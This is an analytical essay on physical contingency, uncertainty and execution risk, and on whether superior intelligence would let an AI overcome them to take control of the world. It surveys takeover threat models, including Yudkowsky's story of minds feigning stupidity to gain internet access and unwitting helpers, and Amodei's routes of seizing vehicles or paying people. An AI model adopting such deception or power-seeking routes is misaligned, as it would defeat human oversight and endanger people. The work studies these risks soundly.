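# Physical contingency, the simulation-to-reality gap and execution risk in plans carried out by AI

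## What can go wrong between a plan and its outcome

In April 1980, eight American helicopters took off on a mission to free the hostages in the United States embassy in Tehran. The plan required at least six working helicopters at a desert refuelling site, but according to the State Department's *After Action Report*, only five could go on. The commander of the joint task force therefore told Washington that he intended to abort, and the President agreed.

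Any plan carried out in the material world depends on things the planner does not control. Machines may break, the weather may change, and one batch of steel differs from the next. Such events are called physical contingency. Engineers, weather forecasters, soldiers and roboticists have each studied a part of it. It has also become a point of dispute about artificial intelligence, because people who disagree about how dangerous a very capable AI would be often disagree about how far good thinking can make up for a lack of luck, spare parts and practice.

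### Four sources of failure

The simplest problem is equipment failure. A car that ran well yesterday does not start this morning. Its owner may know that cars of that age fail to start on roughly one morning in two hundred, without knowing which one.

Weather and other outside events can ruin a plan even when every machine in it works. For example, a storm, a burst water main or another driver's accident can close the road to the airport.

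Materials vary too. A baker follows the usual recipe with a new sack of flour, and the dough comes out sticky because this flour absorbs less water. Similarly, *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) notes that wheeled and legged robots run into debris and random changes in surface and friction, which simulators typically ignore or reduce to simple noise.

The last source is an error in the planner's model of the world. If a driver's map still shows a bridge that the council pulled down last year, a route over that bridge will fail even if the car works and the weather is fine. In robotics, most simulators treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, but real limbs bend and vibrate under load.

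These categories overlap, because what looks like an equipment failure can be partly or wholly a modelling error. A mobile robot's battery voltage drops when the motors draw heavily on it, by an amount that depends on the battery's temperature and age, and the motors then lose force. A robot trained in a simulator without a realistic battery will fall short when it tries a fast movement. The mistake is in the simulator's model, since the battery behaved normally, though an onlooker would see an equipment failure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) gave poor visibility and an "unexpected helicopter failure rate" as the direct causes of the abort. Each helicopter breakdown was an equipment failure, but underestimating how many there would be was a modelling error. A better planner could have corrected the estimate and sent more helicopters, but still would not have known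 which ones would fail.

### Removable and irreducible uncertainty

Estimating the failure rate correctly is different from predicting which helicopter will fail, and statisticians describe the difference using two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic, or removable, uncertainty is ignorance that better data, models or reasoning could end. Aleatoric, or irreducible, uncertainty is what would remain for any planner, using any measurement that physics allows.

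A coin toss shows how hard it can be to tell aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. The outcome looks like pure chance to someone who calls heads or tails in advance, but the standard physical model treats the flip as deterministic, as Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues explain in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (2025). In that model, the coin's starting position, upward push and spin fix the result, and tiny differences in them decide which side comes up. The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a mechanical coin flipper to check this, and a coin that left the machine in exactly the same way landed in exactly the same way, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004). A high-speed camera filming the coin as it leaves the thumb, and a computer solving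 the equations, could therefore in principle predict the side while the coin is still in the air. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues use the same example in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) to show that once the observer knows the coin's physical state, part of the uncertainty that had counted as aleatoric becomes epistemic.

Even without a camera, someone who sees which side of a coin starts on top can predict the toss very slightly better than chance. Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery worked out that a hand-tossed coin wobbles in flight, which keeps its starting side facing up for slightly more than half the time. They predicted that it would land on that side in about 51 percent of tosses. Bartoš and colleagues tested this with 48 people, who flipped coins a total of 350,757 times. The coins landed on their starting side 50.8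 percent of the time and on heads 50.0 percent of the time. The bias toward the starting side varied a good deal from tosser to tosser.

*Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) argues that quantum physics limits how well anyone can predict a coin toss before the thumb moves. The timing of signals in human nerves varies by about a millisecond, which the paper traces to the random jostling of molecules in fluid, and the jostling in turn to quantum effects. With a hand moving at five metres a second, a flip that adds another five, and a coin one centimetre across, a millisecond of jitter leaves the final position uncertain by about half a turn, enough to make either side equally likely. The paper offers this as a plausibility argument, and the estimate is fragile because its figures imply a coin that turns more than 600 times a second.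 An ordinary toss turns a few dozen times a second, so the same jitter shifts the coin by only a few hundredths of a turn, and other unsteadiness in the hand would have to supply the rest of the uncertainty. Even so, someone who can watch the coin rise before betting faces less uncertainty than someone who must bet beforehand, and plans likewise differ in whether they leave room to look before the next step.

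Researchers often distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty more loosely than the definitions above do. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that counts as irreducible within a chosen modelling framework, and notes that a richer model can sometimes find structure in such noise. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues draw the line according to the experimental apparatus available. That convention is sensible for an engineer with a fixed set of instruments, but it doesn't help much with a planner of unlimited intelligence, who might design better ones. The question about such a planner needs the strict sense, in which only physics sets the limit, and that limit is hard to identify for a helicopter or a dust storm.

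The word "removable" can also mislead, because removable uncertainty can't always be removed by thinking. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a relevant proof, and a simple version of it runs as follows. A fair coin toss sets a hidden switch to on or off. The lamp in room B is lit exactly when the switch is on, while the lamp in room A flickers at random regardless of the switch. An observer who watches only room A will know no more about room B after a thousand years than after a minute, but one glance into room B will show whether its lamp is lit.

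In symbols, let $J$ be the switch, $Y$ the lamp in room B and $D$ everything the observer has recorded in room A. The usual decomposition of uncertainty is

$$H(Y \mid D) = H(Y \mid J, D) + I(J; Y \mid D).$$

The left side is the observer's total uncertainty about the lamp. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew the switch, and here it is zero. The second term is the epistemic part, which measures how much the switch would reveal about the lamp, and here it is one bit, however large $D$ grows. All of the uncertainty is therefore the kind that is supposed to be reducible, yet more of the same data doesn't reduce it. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on the means of collecting data as well as on the uncertainty itself. Some epistemic uncertainty can be reduced only with data from a different source.

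The example is extreme because the switch leaves no trace in room A. Young also works out a milder, noisy version, in which a small share $\eta$ of the observations come from the informative place. The observer then needs on the order of $1/\eta$ observations to reduce the uncertainty by much. Tests of machinery often have a similar problem. A year of trials in clean water does not settle how a pump will behave when it draws in sand. The answer can be measured, but reasoning about the clean-water data may not supply it. A person or machine has to run the pump with sand in the water, which takes time and equipment and can itself go wrong.

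### Execution risk and the two gaps

Execution risk is the chance that a plan that is sound on paper fails while people or machines carry it out. A plan is sound on paper if it would succeed provided that the planner's model were right and every part worked as intended.

In robotics, engineers commonly train a robot in simulation before it handles real objects. The training produces a policy, the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well a given policy does in each. If a policy stacks 95 blocks out of 100 in simulation and 70 out of 100 on a real workbench, the performance gap is 25 blocks per 100. The reality gap is whatever differs between the simulated bench and the real one, such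 as the friction of the blocks, the flex in the arm and the lighting.

An inaccurate simulator does not always cause a gap between a policy's performance in simulation and in reality. A policy that grips objects firmly enough may do equally well in both even if the simulator has the friction wrong. For this reason, Aljalbout and colleagues hold that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary. A small performance gap also does not prove that a policy is good, since a policy that drops every block in both settings has a gap of zero.

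Execution risk is different from either gap because a plan can fail even when its model is accurate. If a planner's model is accurate in every respect and correctly gives a pump a one-in-ten chance of seizing up during the job, the plan will still fail one time in ten. Better modelling would not reduce that risk, but a second pump might.

### The step from intelligence to power

Many scenarios of AI catastrophe assume that superior intelligence leads to decisive power. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) divides the usual argument into three claims: superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals, those goals are likely to be bad for humans, and such systems would be able to take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually gathering resources. Physical contingency bears on the third claim. *Takeover Not Required* (2025), a single-author essay that the Machine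 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published without endorsing it as the institute's view, includes the same step. In its account, AI systems at some point acquire enough "operational capacity" to carry out plans for goals that are incompatible with human survival. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, part of a Cold Takes series about AI systems that disempower humans entirely, states the conclusion in its title.

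Operational capacity ultimately means laboratories, factories, vehicles and power stations, or people willing to run them. All four sources of failure are common in these settings. A scenario in which an AI takes control has to explain how the AI would overcome these failures or avoid them. An argument that goes straight from "smarter" to "in control" leaves out physical problems such as a pump seizing up.

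Grace doubts that the step is as automatic as it looks. Money, allies and a reputation for trustworthiness also bring power, and an AI might lack them. Some tasks may also leave little room to improve on human performance. For example, Grace thinks an AI probably could not forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. But Grace guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement overall. One place to look for it is competition, where success depends on being better than the opponent.

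People often confuse three separate questions about a planner: whether it can predict the future, whether it can control it, and whether it needs to do either to win. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot change it. A cyclist cannot predict the next gust of wind but stays upright by correcting after each one. A good poker player can neither predict nor control the cards but still wins money from the other players.

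### Where the positions part

Four positions recur in the debate.

- The world limits every planner: Clausewitz, in *On War*, gave the name friction to the many small difficulties that make real war differ from war on paper, and in the same spirit Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, holds that a machine of general intelligence might find the best possible gamble in a war, which would remain a gamble.
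- Intelligence overcomes the limits, because a better planner picks plans that need less luck, carries spares, corrects its course as it goes and stays away from the parts of the world it cannot predict.
- Intelligence moves the surprises, much as new military technologies, according to Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, appear to reduce some kinds of friction while they amplify others and perhaps add new ones.
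- Digital means avoid the problem, because an AI could gain power through computers, money and communication and leave the machines, with their breakdowns, to other people.

Some of the disagreement is about facts. One question is how much of the uncertainty in a given field is irreducible in the strict sense, which has been measured best in weather forecasting. Another is whether quick correction can replace long-range prediction when a military operation or a power grid is at stake, as it does on a bicycle. People also disagree about whether spare parts and simulated practice make a long plan reliable or share its hidden weaknesses, whether searching harder through a faulty model finds better plans or only more misleading ones, and whether anyone can work out a factory's know-how from books and physics without running the factory. For the digital route, they disagree about how long a plan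 can stay inside computers before it needs something moved, built or repaired.

The rest of the disagreement is about the standard for judging a planner. People who stress the limits tend to compare the planner with certainty, while those who expect intelligence to overcome the limits compare it with human opponents. A plan that fails one time in five is far from certain to work, but it may be more than good enough against opponents whose plans fail more often.

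## The case that the physical world limits every planner

Clausewitz, a Prussian officer in the Napoleonic Wars, thought that the ideas behind a military plan were usually simple but hard to carry out. He gives the example of a traveller who expects to cover two more stages on the high road before the day ends. The traveller finds no fresh horses at the next-to-last station, then the country turns hilly, the road gets worse and night falls, and he is glad to reach a miserable inn. Similarly, in war, fog can hide the enemy or stop a report from reaching the general, and rain can make a battalion's three-hour march take eight.

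An army consists of individuals, and Clausewitz notes that even the least important of them can cause a delay. Friction can therefore arise anywhere in an army, whereas in a machine it occurs at a few points that an engineer can oil. He also held that nobody can learn about friction from theory alone. A commander who overcomes obstacles by force of will wears out the army too. Still, Clausewitz wanted generals to understand friction so that they would overcome it where possible and not expect a level of precision that friction makes impossible.

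### Why better technology might not remove friction

By the 1990s some American officers expected sensors and computers to let a commander see everything on a battlefield. Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, argues that they were mistaken. Watts, a retired Air Force officer who had worked on the official survey of air power in the 1991 Gulf War, traces friction to three sources that he considers permanent:

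- the limits of human bodies and minds, which combat makes worse
- information that lies scattered across places, people and time, so that nobody can collect all of it
- small, unnoticed differences that grow into large ones, as chaos theory describes.

Much of the evidence comes from the Gulf War. The American-led coalition had some of the world's most advanced equipment and won easily, but it still met friction at every level. On the second and third nights, low cloud over Baghdad spoiled more than half of the planned strikes by F-117 stealth aircraft. The coalition also wanted to destroy Iraq's nuclear programme, but Iraq had switched to three parallel methods of enriching uranium and hidden the work after an Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981. Laser-guided bombs could hit a chosen building, but by the last days of the war the coalition had identified fewer than half of the sites.

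Watts also judges that the gap in friction between winner and loser was about as wide in 1991 as in Germany's conquest of France in 1940, despite fifty years of new technology. This judgment is much weaker evidence because, as he admits, nobody has a scale for measuring friction.

The point about scattered information comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can gather the knowledge that a market uses. Separate individuals hold much of it, and some of it comes into being only when they have to make a choice. Watts finds the same problem in war. In 1993, Western observers were still arguing about whether the coalition had destroyed enough of Iraq's Republican Guard to stop it from threatening the country's neighbours. In October 1994, Guard units with surviving tanks moved towards Kuwait again. A perfect count of the tanks in 1991 would have narrowed the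 question but not settled it, because the answer depended partly on a decision that the Iraqi government had not yet made.

Watts illustrates how small differences grow with a computer model that Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa built at the RAND Corporation. In the model, two armies wear each other down, and each calls for reinforcements when the state of the battle crosses a threshold. Against 500 Blue troops, Red won a battle that it started with 884 troops and lost one that it started with 1,623. Such reversals generally disappeared when the modellers fixed the timing of the reinforcements in advance, so they came from decisions that respond to the battle. The modellers warned against assuming that real battles behave this way. The model contains no chance, so a planner could calculate the winner from the exact starting numbers but could predict the wrong one if those numbers were slightly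 off. How much that matters depends on how accurately anyone can measure a real army.

The argument depends most on human limits. The historian Douglas Southall Freeman wrote that Confederate soldiers in Virginia could stand almost anything for four days but usually broke down on the fifth, and Watts sees the same limit in the exhausted coalition commanders of 1991. In 112 air battles from the last year or so of the Vietnam War, 81 percent of the aircrews shot down had noticed the attack too late or not at all. Technology helped with this in later trials, where fighters with a data link that showed each pilot where everyone was beat similar fighters without it by at least four to one. Watts replies that once both sides have the link, the outcome again depends on how well the pilots think.

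This reply does not work against a machine, because the two sides would no longer have the same kind of brain. Watts was writing about wars between humans, and he says friction will keep its power as long as human limitations "remain an integral part of war". An AI planner would not get tired, but it would still face scattered information and small measurement errors, and any people it relied on would still get tired.

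### The best gamble and the prepared defence

The political scientist Weisiger applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad mental abilities that could make better and faster decisions than people. The essay covers states that use AGI in war, not machines that act on their own.

Its main historical example is again France in 1940. The German plan depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come, and the Allies sent troops into the Low Countries while German armour advanced through the Ardennes. If French and British generals had recognised the deception sooner and diverted those troops, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. Weisiger argues that even an AGI's best plan would have remained a gamble, because no amount of planning could have determined how quickly the Allies would catch on.

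Game theory gives a reason why this might hold for any planner. Suppose that an attacker must choose between two mountain passes, and the defender can guard only one. The attack succeeds if the chosen pass is unguarded. If the defender decides by tossing a fair coin and keeps the result secret, an attacker who picks the northern pass with probability $p$ succeeds with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

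The value of $p$ makes no difference, so greater intelligence gives no advantage. Weisiger holds that experienced opponents learn to be unpredictable in this way, which game theorists call playing a mixed strategy. The result is exact for this setup, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can spot the defenders from the air or find a third pass.

Weisiger also expects a newly deployed military AGI to have blind spots that enemies would search for. *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (Hughes, 2020) describes how researchers used a few strips of tape to make a driverless car read a stop sign as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. That system was far simpler than current ones, so the example shows that such weaknesses can exist, but not how common they will be.

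On the battlefield, modern firepower makes it dangerous to gather forces in one place, while defenders spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time. A machine that could simulate the fighting accurately might find the way through with the fewest losses, but Weisiger argues that those losses would still be heavy: "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". New weapons also prompt countermeasures. In Ukraine, both sides have used jamming and simple netting against drones. Because no system survives for long against an equal opponent, an army run by an AGI would need a constant supply of new drones and vehicles, and what it could do would be limited by how fast factories could replace them.

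The limits on land apply mainly between advanced armies when at least one of them is already dug in. Weisiger accepts that the gap would widen between armies that use advanced AI well and armies unprepared for modern war, and thinks an AGI might outperform people most in cyberattack.

### What an idea needs before it becomes power

Critics of AI takeover scenarios imagine a machine that has brilliant ideas but no army, factory or workforce. *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, a 2023 essay in the newsletter Understanding AI, uses the physicist Leo Szilard as its example. In 1939 Szilard realised that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb. He couldn't build one himself, so he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. Building the bomb took tens of thousands of people, billions of dollars and about six years, and President Truman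 then decided how to use it. An AI that invented a weapon would likewise need help to build it, and might lose control of it to the helpers.

The essay adds that an AI would depend on people even after a victory. Technicians keep power lines, networks and data centres running, and if they all died, the AI would soon stop too. This part of the argument weakens as robots improve, and they might one day replace the technicians, but in 2023 few if any robots could repair a buried cable or replace a failed server, and people still had to repair the robots.

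Time is a resource as well. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten to build and fit out. A faster thinker could shorten the design work but would still have to wait for concrete to set, parts to arrive and tests to finish. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could master Go by playing against itself because a computer can simulate the game exactly. Researchers can't test a new drug this way, because they have to give it to living cells and wait for the effects. The fighter and carrier timelines don't establish a minimum time for any project, because human organisations also lose years to budgets, meetings and changes of mind.

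Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, extend the point from single projects to whole societies. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without becoming independent agents, and they object to treating it like a separate species. As a review in Jotwell explains, they divide technological change into invention, innovation (making an invention useful) and diffusion (getting many people to adopt it). A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool. On this account, a more intelligent model changes little until people and institutions use it.

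Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". The word "should" matters because physics does not stop a government or company from handing its factories to an AI, and if enough of them did, the AI would no longer lack resources.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence

José Luis Ricón's *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that large social events, like coin tosses called in advance, contain a lot of noise that even a superintelligence could not realistically predict. Ricón discusses a scenario in which an AI throws cupcakes at a puppy in a carefully controlled room and sets off a chain of accidents that leads to a civil war in Brazil. He doubts that anyone could build a model of the world accurate enough to predict such a chain. He expects an AGI to predict large social processes about as well as a very smart person with some specialised computing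 power.

The same essay discusses the writer Curtis Yarvin's argument that the most useful patterns in the world are also the simplest, so modest intelligence finds most of them. His example is that a person understands addition much better than a cat does, but a superintelligence would not understand it much better than a person. Yarvin adds that rocket engineers still need test stands because no simulator always matches reality, and concludes that an AI would have to test its machines too. Ricón finds this reasonable but not conclusive, since better automated engineering might reduce the need for tests. The addition example also favors Yarvin because people have already mastered addition, but not protein folding. Ricón points out that DeepMind's AlphaFold does in hours protein folding work that nobody can do by thinking.

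### The argument as numbered premises

These writers have different subjects, but their arguments fit together as follows.

1. Prediction: some of the facts that decide whether a plan succeeds are unavailable to any planner beforehand, because they depend on chance, on differences too small to measure or on choices that people have not yet made.
2. Resources: a plan in the physical world needs materials, machines, labour and time, including time for tests, and intelligence alone supplies none of them.
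3. Opponents: capable opponents hide, prepare, act unpredictably and adapt to whatever is beating them.
4. No way round: a more intelligent planner cannot avoid most of these difficulties by choosing another plan, correcting its course, keeping spares or getting other people to provide what it lacks.
5. Therefore greater intelligence does not by itself bring reliable success in the physical world.

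Proponents defend the fourth premise least. They give many examples of plans that met friction, but few of planners that looked for a way around it and found none. The closest they come to an argument for the premise is the doubt, raised in the newsletter essay, that an AI without friends, family or a face could inspire the loyalty that a long conspiracy needs. But an AI that couldn't inspire loyalty could still hire people who believed they were working for an ordinary company.

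The conclusion also has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that no planner can succeed reliably, however intelligent it is. Weisiger comes closest to this, writing that even a perfect intelligence would "still lose a significant portion of the time", but the claim covers only highly competitive settings such as war. Watts makes a different claim, that nobody can eliminate friction but the outcome depends on which side has less of it. In the Gulf War, the coalition had plenty of friction and still won very reliably. Iraq lost 33 aircraft in air-to-air combat, and the coalition is thought to have lost one.

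Yarvin and Ricón both hold the weak version, which is only that each further gain in intelligence helps less than the last. For a while Ricón thought this meant AI would not be dangerous, because the danger seemed to require powers of prediction that no machine could have. He changed his mind after imagining a company the size of Google whose staff could share thoughts directly, remember as much as they liked and think a hundred times faster than ordinary people. Such a company could not predict a coin toss or a civil war, but Ricón concluded that, given enough time, it could threaten humanity's existence.

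## The case that a more intelligent planner overcomes these limits

Neither Ricón's imagined company nor anyone trying to stop it could predict a coin toss. People who think a very intelligent planner would overcome friction start from this point. They can accept most of what Watts and Weisiger say about chance, scattered information and slow factories, but they think a better planner could avoid most of these difficulties. They argue that it only has to beat human opponents, can choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events, and needs fewer experiments because it learns more from each observation.

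### Opponents face the same weather

A storm that grounds one side's aircraft will often ground the other side's too. Physics also limits both sides. An AI's engines could be no more efficient than thermodynamics allows, as *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out, but neither could anyone else's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, described a contest of this kind in his story *That Alien Message* (2008). Humanity discovers that it lives in a simulation run by aliens who think far more slowly than humans. The humans study alien psychology, pretend to be stupid and persuade the aliens to give them internet access. They then send orders to alien laboratories and pay an unwitting helper to mix the contents of some vials, which assemble themselves into tiny machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. The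 humans have no factories in the aliens' world, but they win because the aliens never notice the contest.

The story illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it. It gives the humans a speed advantage of about sixty billion to one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, assumes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI would work at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times human speed, three days would give the planner about ten months to think. The story also assumes that the vials work.

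Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) makes a more modest version of the claim. It describes AI systems as a country of fifty million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as the rest of the world. Amodei thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. The systems would have no bodies, but they could seize existing machines such as self-driving cars, build robots, or pay people to act for them. He expects countermeasures such as defensive drones to work only if the defenders have comparably powerful AI. The argument is therefore much weaker if the defenders do have such AI.

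Bad luck also doesn't always affect both sides equally. During the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, poor visibility and broken helicopters hurt only the Americans, because the people holding the hostages didn't have to fly anywhere. More can go wrong for an attacker who has to do something difficult than for a defender who can stay put, and an AI trying to take power would often be the attacker.

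### Plans that work either way

Someone who has to be in another city by noon can fly that morning or take a train the evening before. The traveller who takes the train doesn't need to know whether the airport will be foggy. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* describes something similar in pinball, where skilled players keep the ball on paths that score points.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, extend this idea to gaps in scientific knowledge. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and its website answers common objections. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they suggest that a planner could sometimes skip tests by building a device that works under all ten of its best guesses about how the world works. They give the example of GPS satellites,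 which engineers designed to keep time either with or without the correction from Einstein's theory. Because launching another space probe is expensive, engineers also fit each one with general-purpose instruments that people can control from Earth when they think of a new experiment.

This only works if one of the guesses is correct. If there is a 95 percent chance that the ten guesses include the truth, even a perfectly built device will fail one time in twenty, and more often if the planner has overestimated that chance. Preparing for every guess also takes resources. A second clock setting requires few, but a bridge designed for ten kinds of soil needs deeper foundations than a bridge designed for one. Similarly, an attacker facing Weisiger's unpredictable defender would need two armies to send a full army through each mountain pass. A planner with enough resources can often prepare for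 several possibilities instead of predicting which one is true, but an AI that is still trying to gain power may not have those resources.

### Getting more from fewer experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that very fast minds would still have to wait for the world. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip in which two hours go on riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains. In general, if a share $f$ of a job becomes $k$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

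$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}.$$

With $f = 2/3$ and $k = 10$, the trip is 2.5 times as fast, and no car could make it more than three times as fast. If thinking takes up two-thirds of a research project and experiments take the rest, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster will still need just over a third of the original time to finish the project.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that better thinking also reduces the time spent on physical experiments. A researcher may realise that earlier observations already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. Many rough tests run in parallel can replace one slow, careful test. A researcher skilled at interpreting messy data can run several experiments at once and untangle the results afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that asks a laboratory for one bacterium able to produce every drug it wants to try, where a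 human team might order the drugs one at a time.

Their main historical example is the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Those savings were modest, but researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment, which suggests that a project that had those methods from the start could have been much shorter. However, people had to build the better equipment first, so the example doesn't separate the effect of thinking from the effect of new machines.

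They also discuss general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which astronomers tested in 1919 by photographing stars near the sun during an eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares say that careful thinkers didn't need to wait for the photographs, because the theory already explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. In their view, scientists insist on new observations mainly to guard against hindsight, bias and cheating, and a better reasoner would not need that protection. This seems right about the eclipse, but the argument still relies on many earlier observations. The drift is about a hundredth of a degree per century, and astronomers had needed long and precise telescope records to find it.

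### The falling apple

*That Alien Message* makes a more extreme claim about learning from little data. In the story, aliens send Earth a picture of about four million bits, encoded in a pattern of flickering stars. Another picture arrives every ten years, and after a few of them human physicists can predict the next one. Yudkowsky then says that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would need no more than three frames to come up with general relativity as a serious hypothesis, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

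Yudkowsky admits there is a limit on what anyone can deduce from data. One bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. But this limit is very high, since twenty well-chosen bits can pick out one possibility in a million, and he thinks human scientists come nowhere near it. He also says that a bit carries no information about something it is unrelated to, which is the problem Young's observer has in room A.

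The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replied in 2023 that many theories would fit so few frames. The apple speeds up as it falls, which could mean that the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or that the camera is on a spaceship accelerating upwards. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. Someone who prefers simple theories and has never heard of the Earth has little reason to believe in such an object.

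Watching two apples would not help, because two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder. To measure this kind of attraction, Henry Cavendish had to use 160-kilogram balls and a very sensitive balance, and shield the apparatus from draughts. According to titotal, nobody could do such an experiment by accident, and thousands more frames of falling apples would add almost nothing to the first twenty.

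The rule for updating beliefs on evidence shows why more thinking can't solve this problem. For two theories $A$ and $B$ and a set of frames $D$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If both theories predict the frames equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the odds between the theories are the same as before the apple fell. A cleverer observer can think of more theories and calculate their predictions more accurately, but can't use frames on which the theories agree to choose between them.

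Part of this dispute is about what Yudkowsky meant. titotal takes him to mean that a superintelligence would think general relativity reasonably likely, but the passage can also mean only that the theory would occur to it. The weaker claim is easier to believe. Einstein began from the thought that someone in a closed room could not tell gravity from the room's acceleration, which is the same ambiguity as in titotal's spaceship. But a long list that includes the right theory is not much use to an engineer who needs to know which one to rely on.

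Sometimes, though, the engineer doesn't need to know which theory is right. Someone who only wants to catch the apple can use any of them, because they all predict the same position half a second from now. A planner needs an experiment only when the remaining theories make different predictions about whether its plan will work. A real AI would also start with far more than three frames, as titotal acknowledges, since it could read about Cavendish's measurement and every later one. The apple dispute therefore shows that some experiments are unavoidable, but it gives little indication of how many a well-read AI would need.

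### Amodei and the returns to intelligence

Amodei takes a position between the two sides. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics, where it means how much one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. In the same way, Amodei suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and what else the task needs. He lists five things that limit it:

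- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to follow one another
- the need for data, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few results to choose between them
- complexity, because even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can
- constraints from humans, including laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
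- the laws of physics.

Some of these limits loosen over time. Intelligent planners could design a bigger particle accelerator, or find ways to use cells in a dish to learn what now requires experiments on live animals. Amodei therefore expects other shortages to hold intelligence back heavily at first, then less as it finds ways around them. The laws of physics would stay fixed. The human constraints bind only an AI that respects them. Amodei notes that an AI with bad goals might break laws or harm people, so these limits restrain a dangerous system less than a helpful one.

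His most detailed evidence comes from biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. The same few people tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. The CRISPR delay is good evidence that someone could have had the idea sooner, but weaker evidence about the treatments that followed, because they still had to go through trials.

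In a forum discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter objected that Amodei seemed to assume AI would stay only a little smarter than the smartest humans for five to ten years. Amodei had partly answered this in a footnote, where he wrote that AI would probably help build better AI but that the effect would be "smaller than you might imagine", because returns to intelligence diminish. He now gives that effect much more weight. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to build its successors.

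This change concerns work done mostly on computers. AI research needs experiments too, but they run on chips, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that there was a good chance a shortage of computing power would not hold such research back. Better software does not make cells in a dish grow faster, and Amodei's estimate for medicine has changed much less. In 2024 he thought AI might defeat most diseases within five to ten years of becoming powerful enough, and in September 2026 he still wrote of curing most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

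### How large the lead has to be

For the position to succeed, the AI's advantage has to be large compared with the role of luck. Suppose that each side's result in a contest is its skill plus a random amount of luck, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ and is independent for the two sides. If the AI's skill exceeds its opponent's by $\Delta$, it wins with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

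where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A lead of $0.2\sigma$ wins 56 percent of the time, a lead of $\sigma$ wins 76 percent and a lead of $3\sigma$ wins 98 percent. A storm that costs both sides the same amount makes no difference, since it cancels out. The model is crude, but it shows how a contest can be full of luck and still have a predictable winner.

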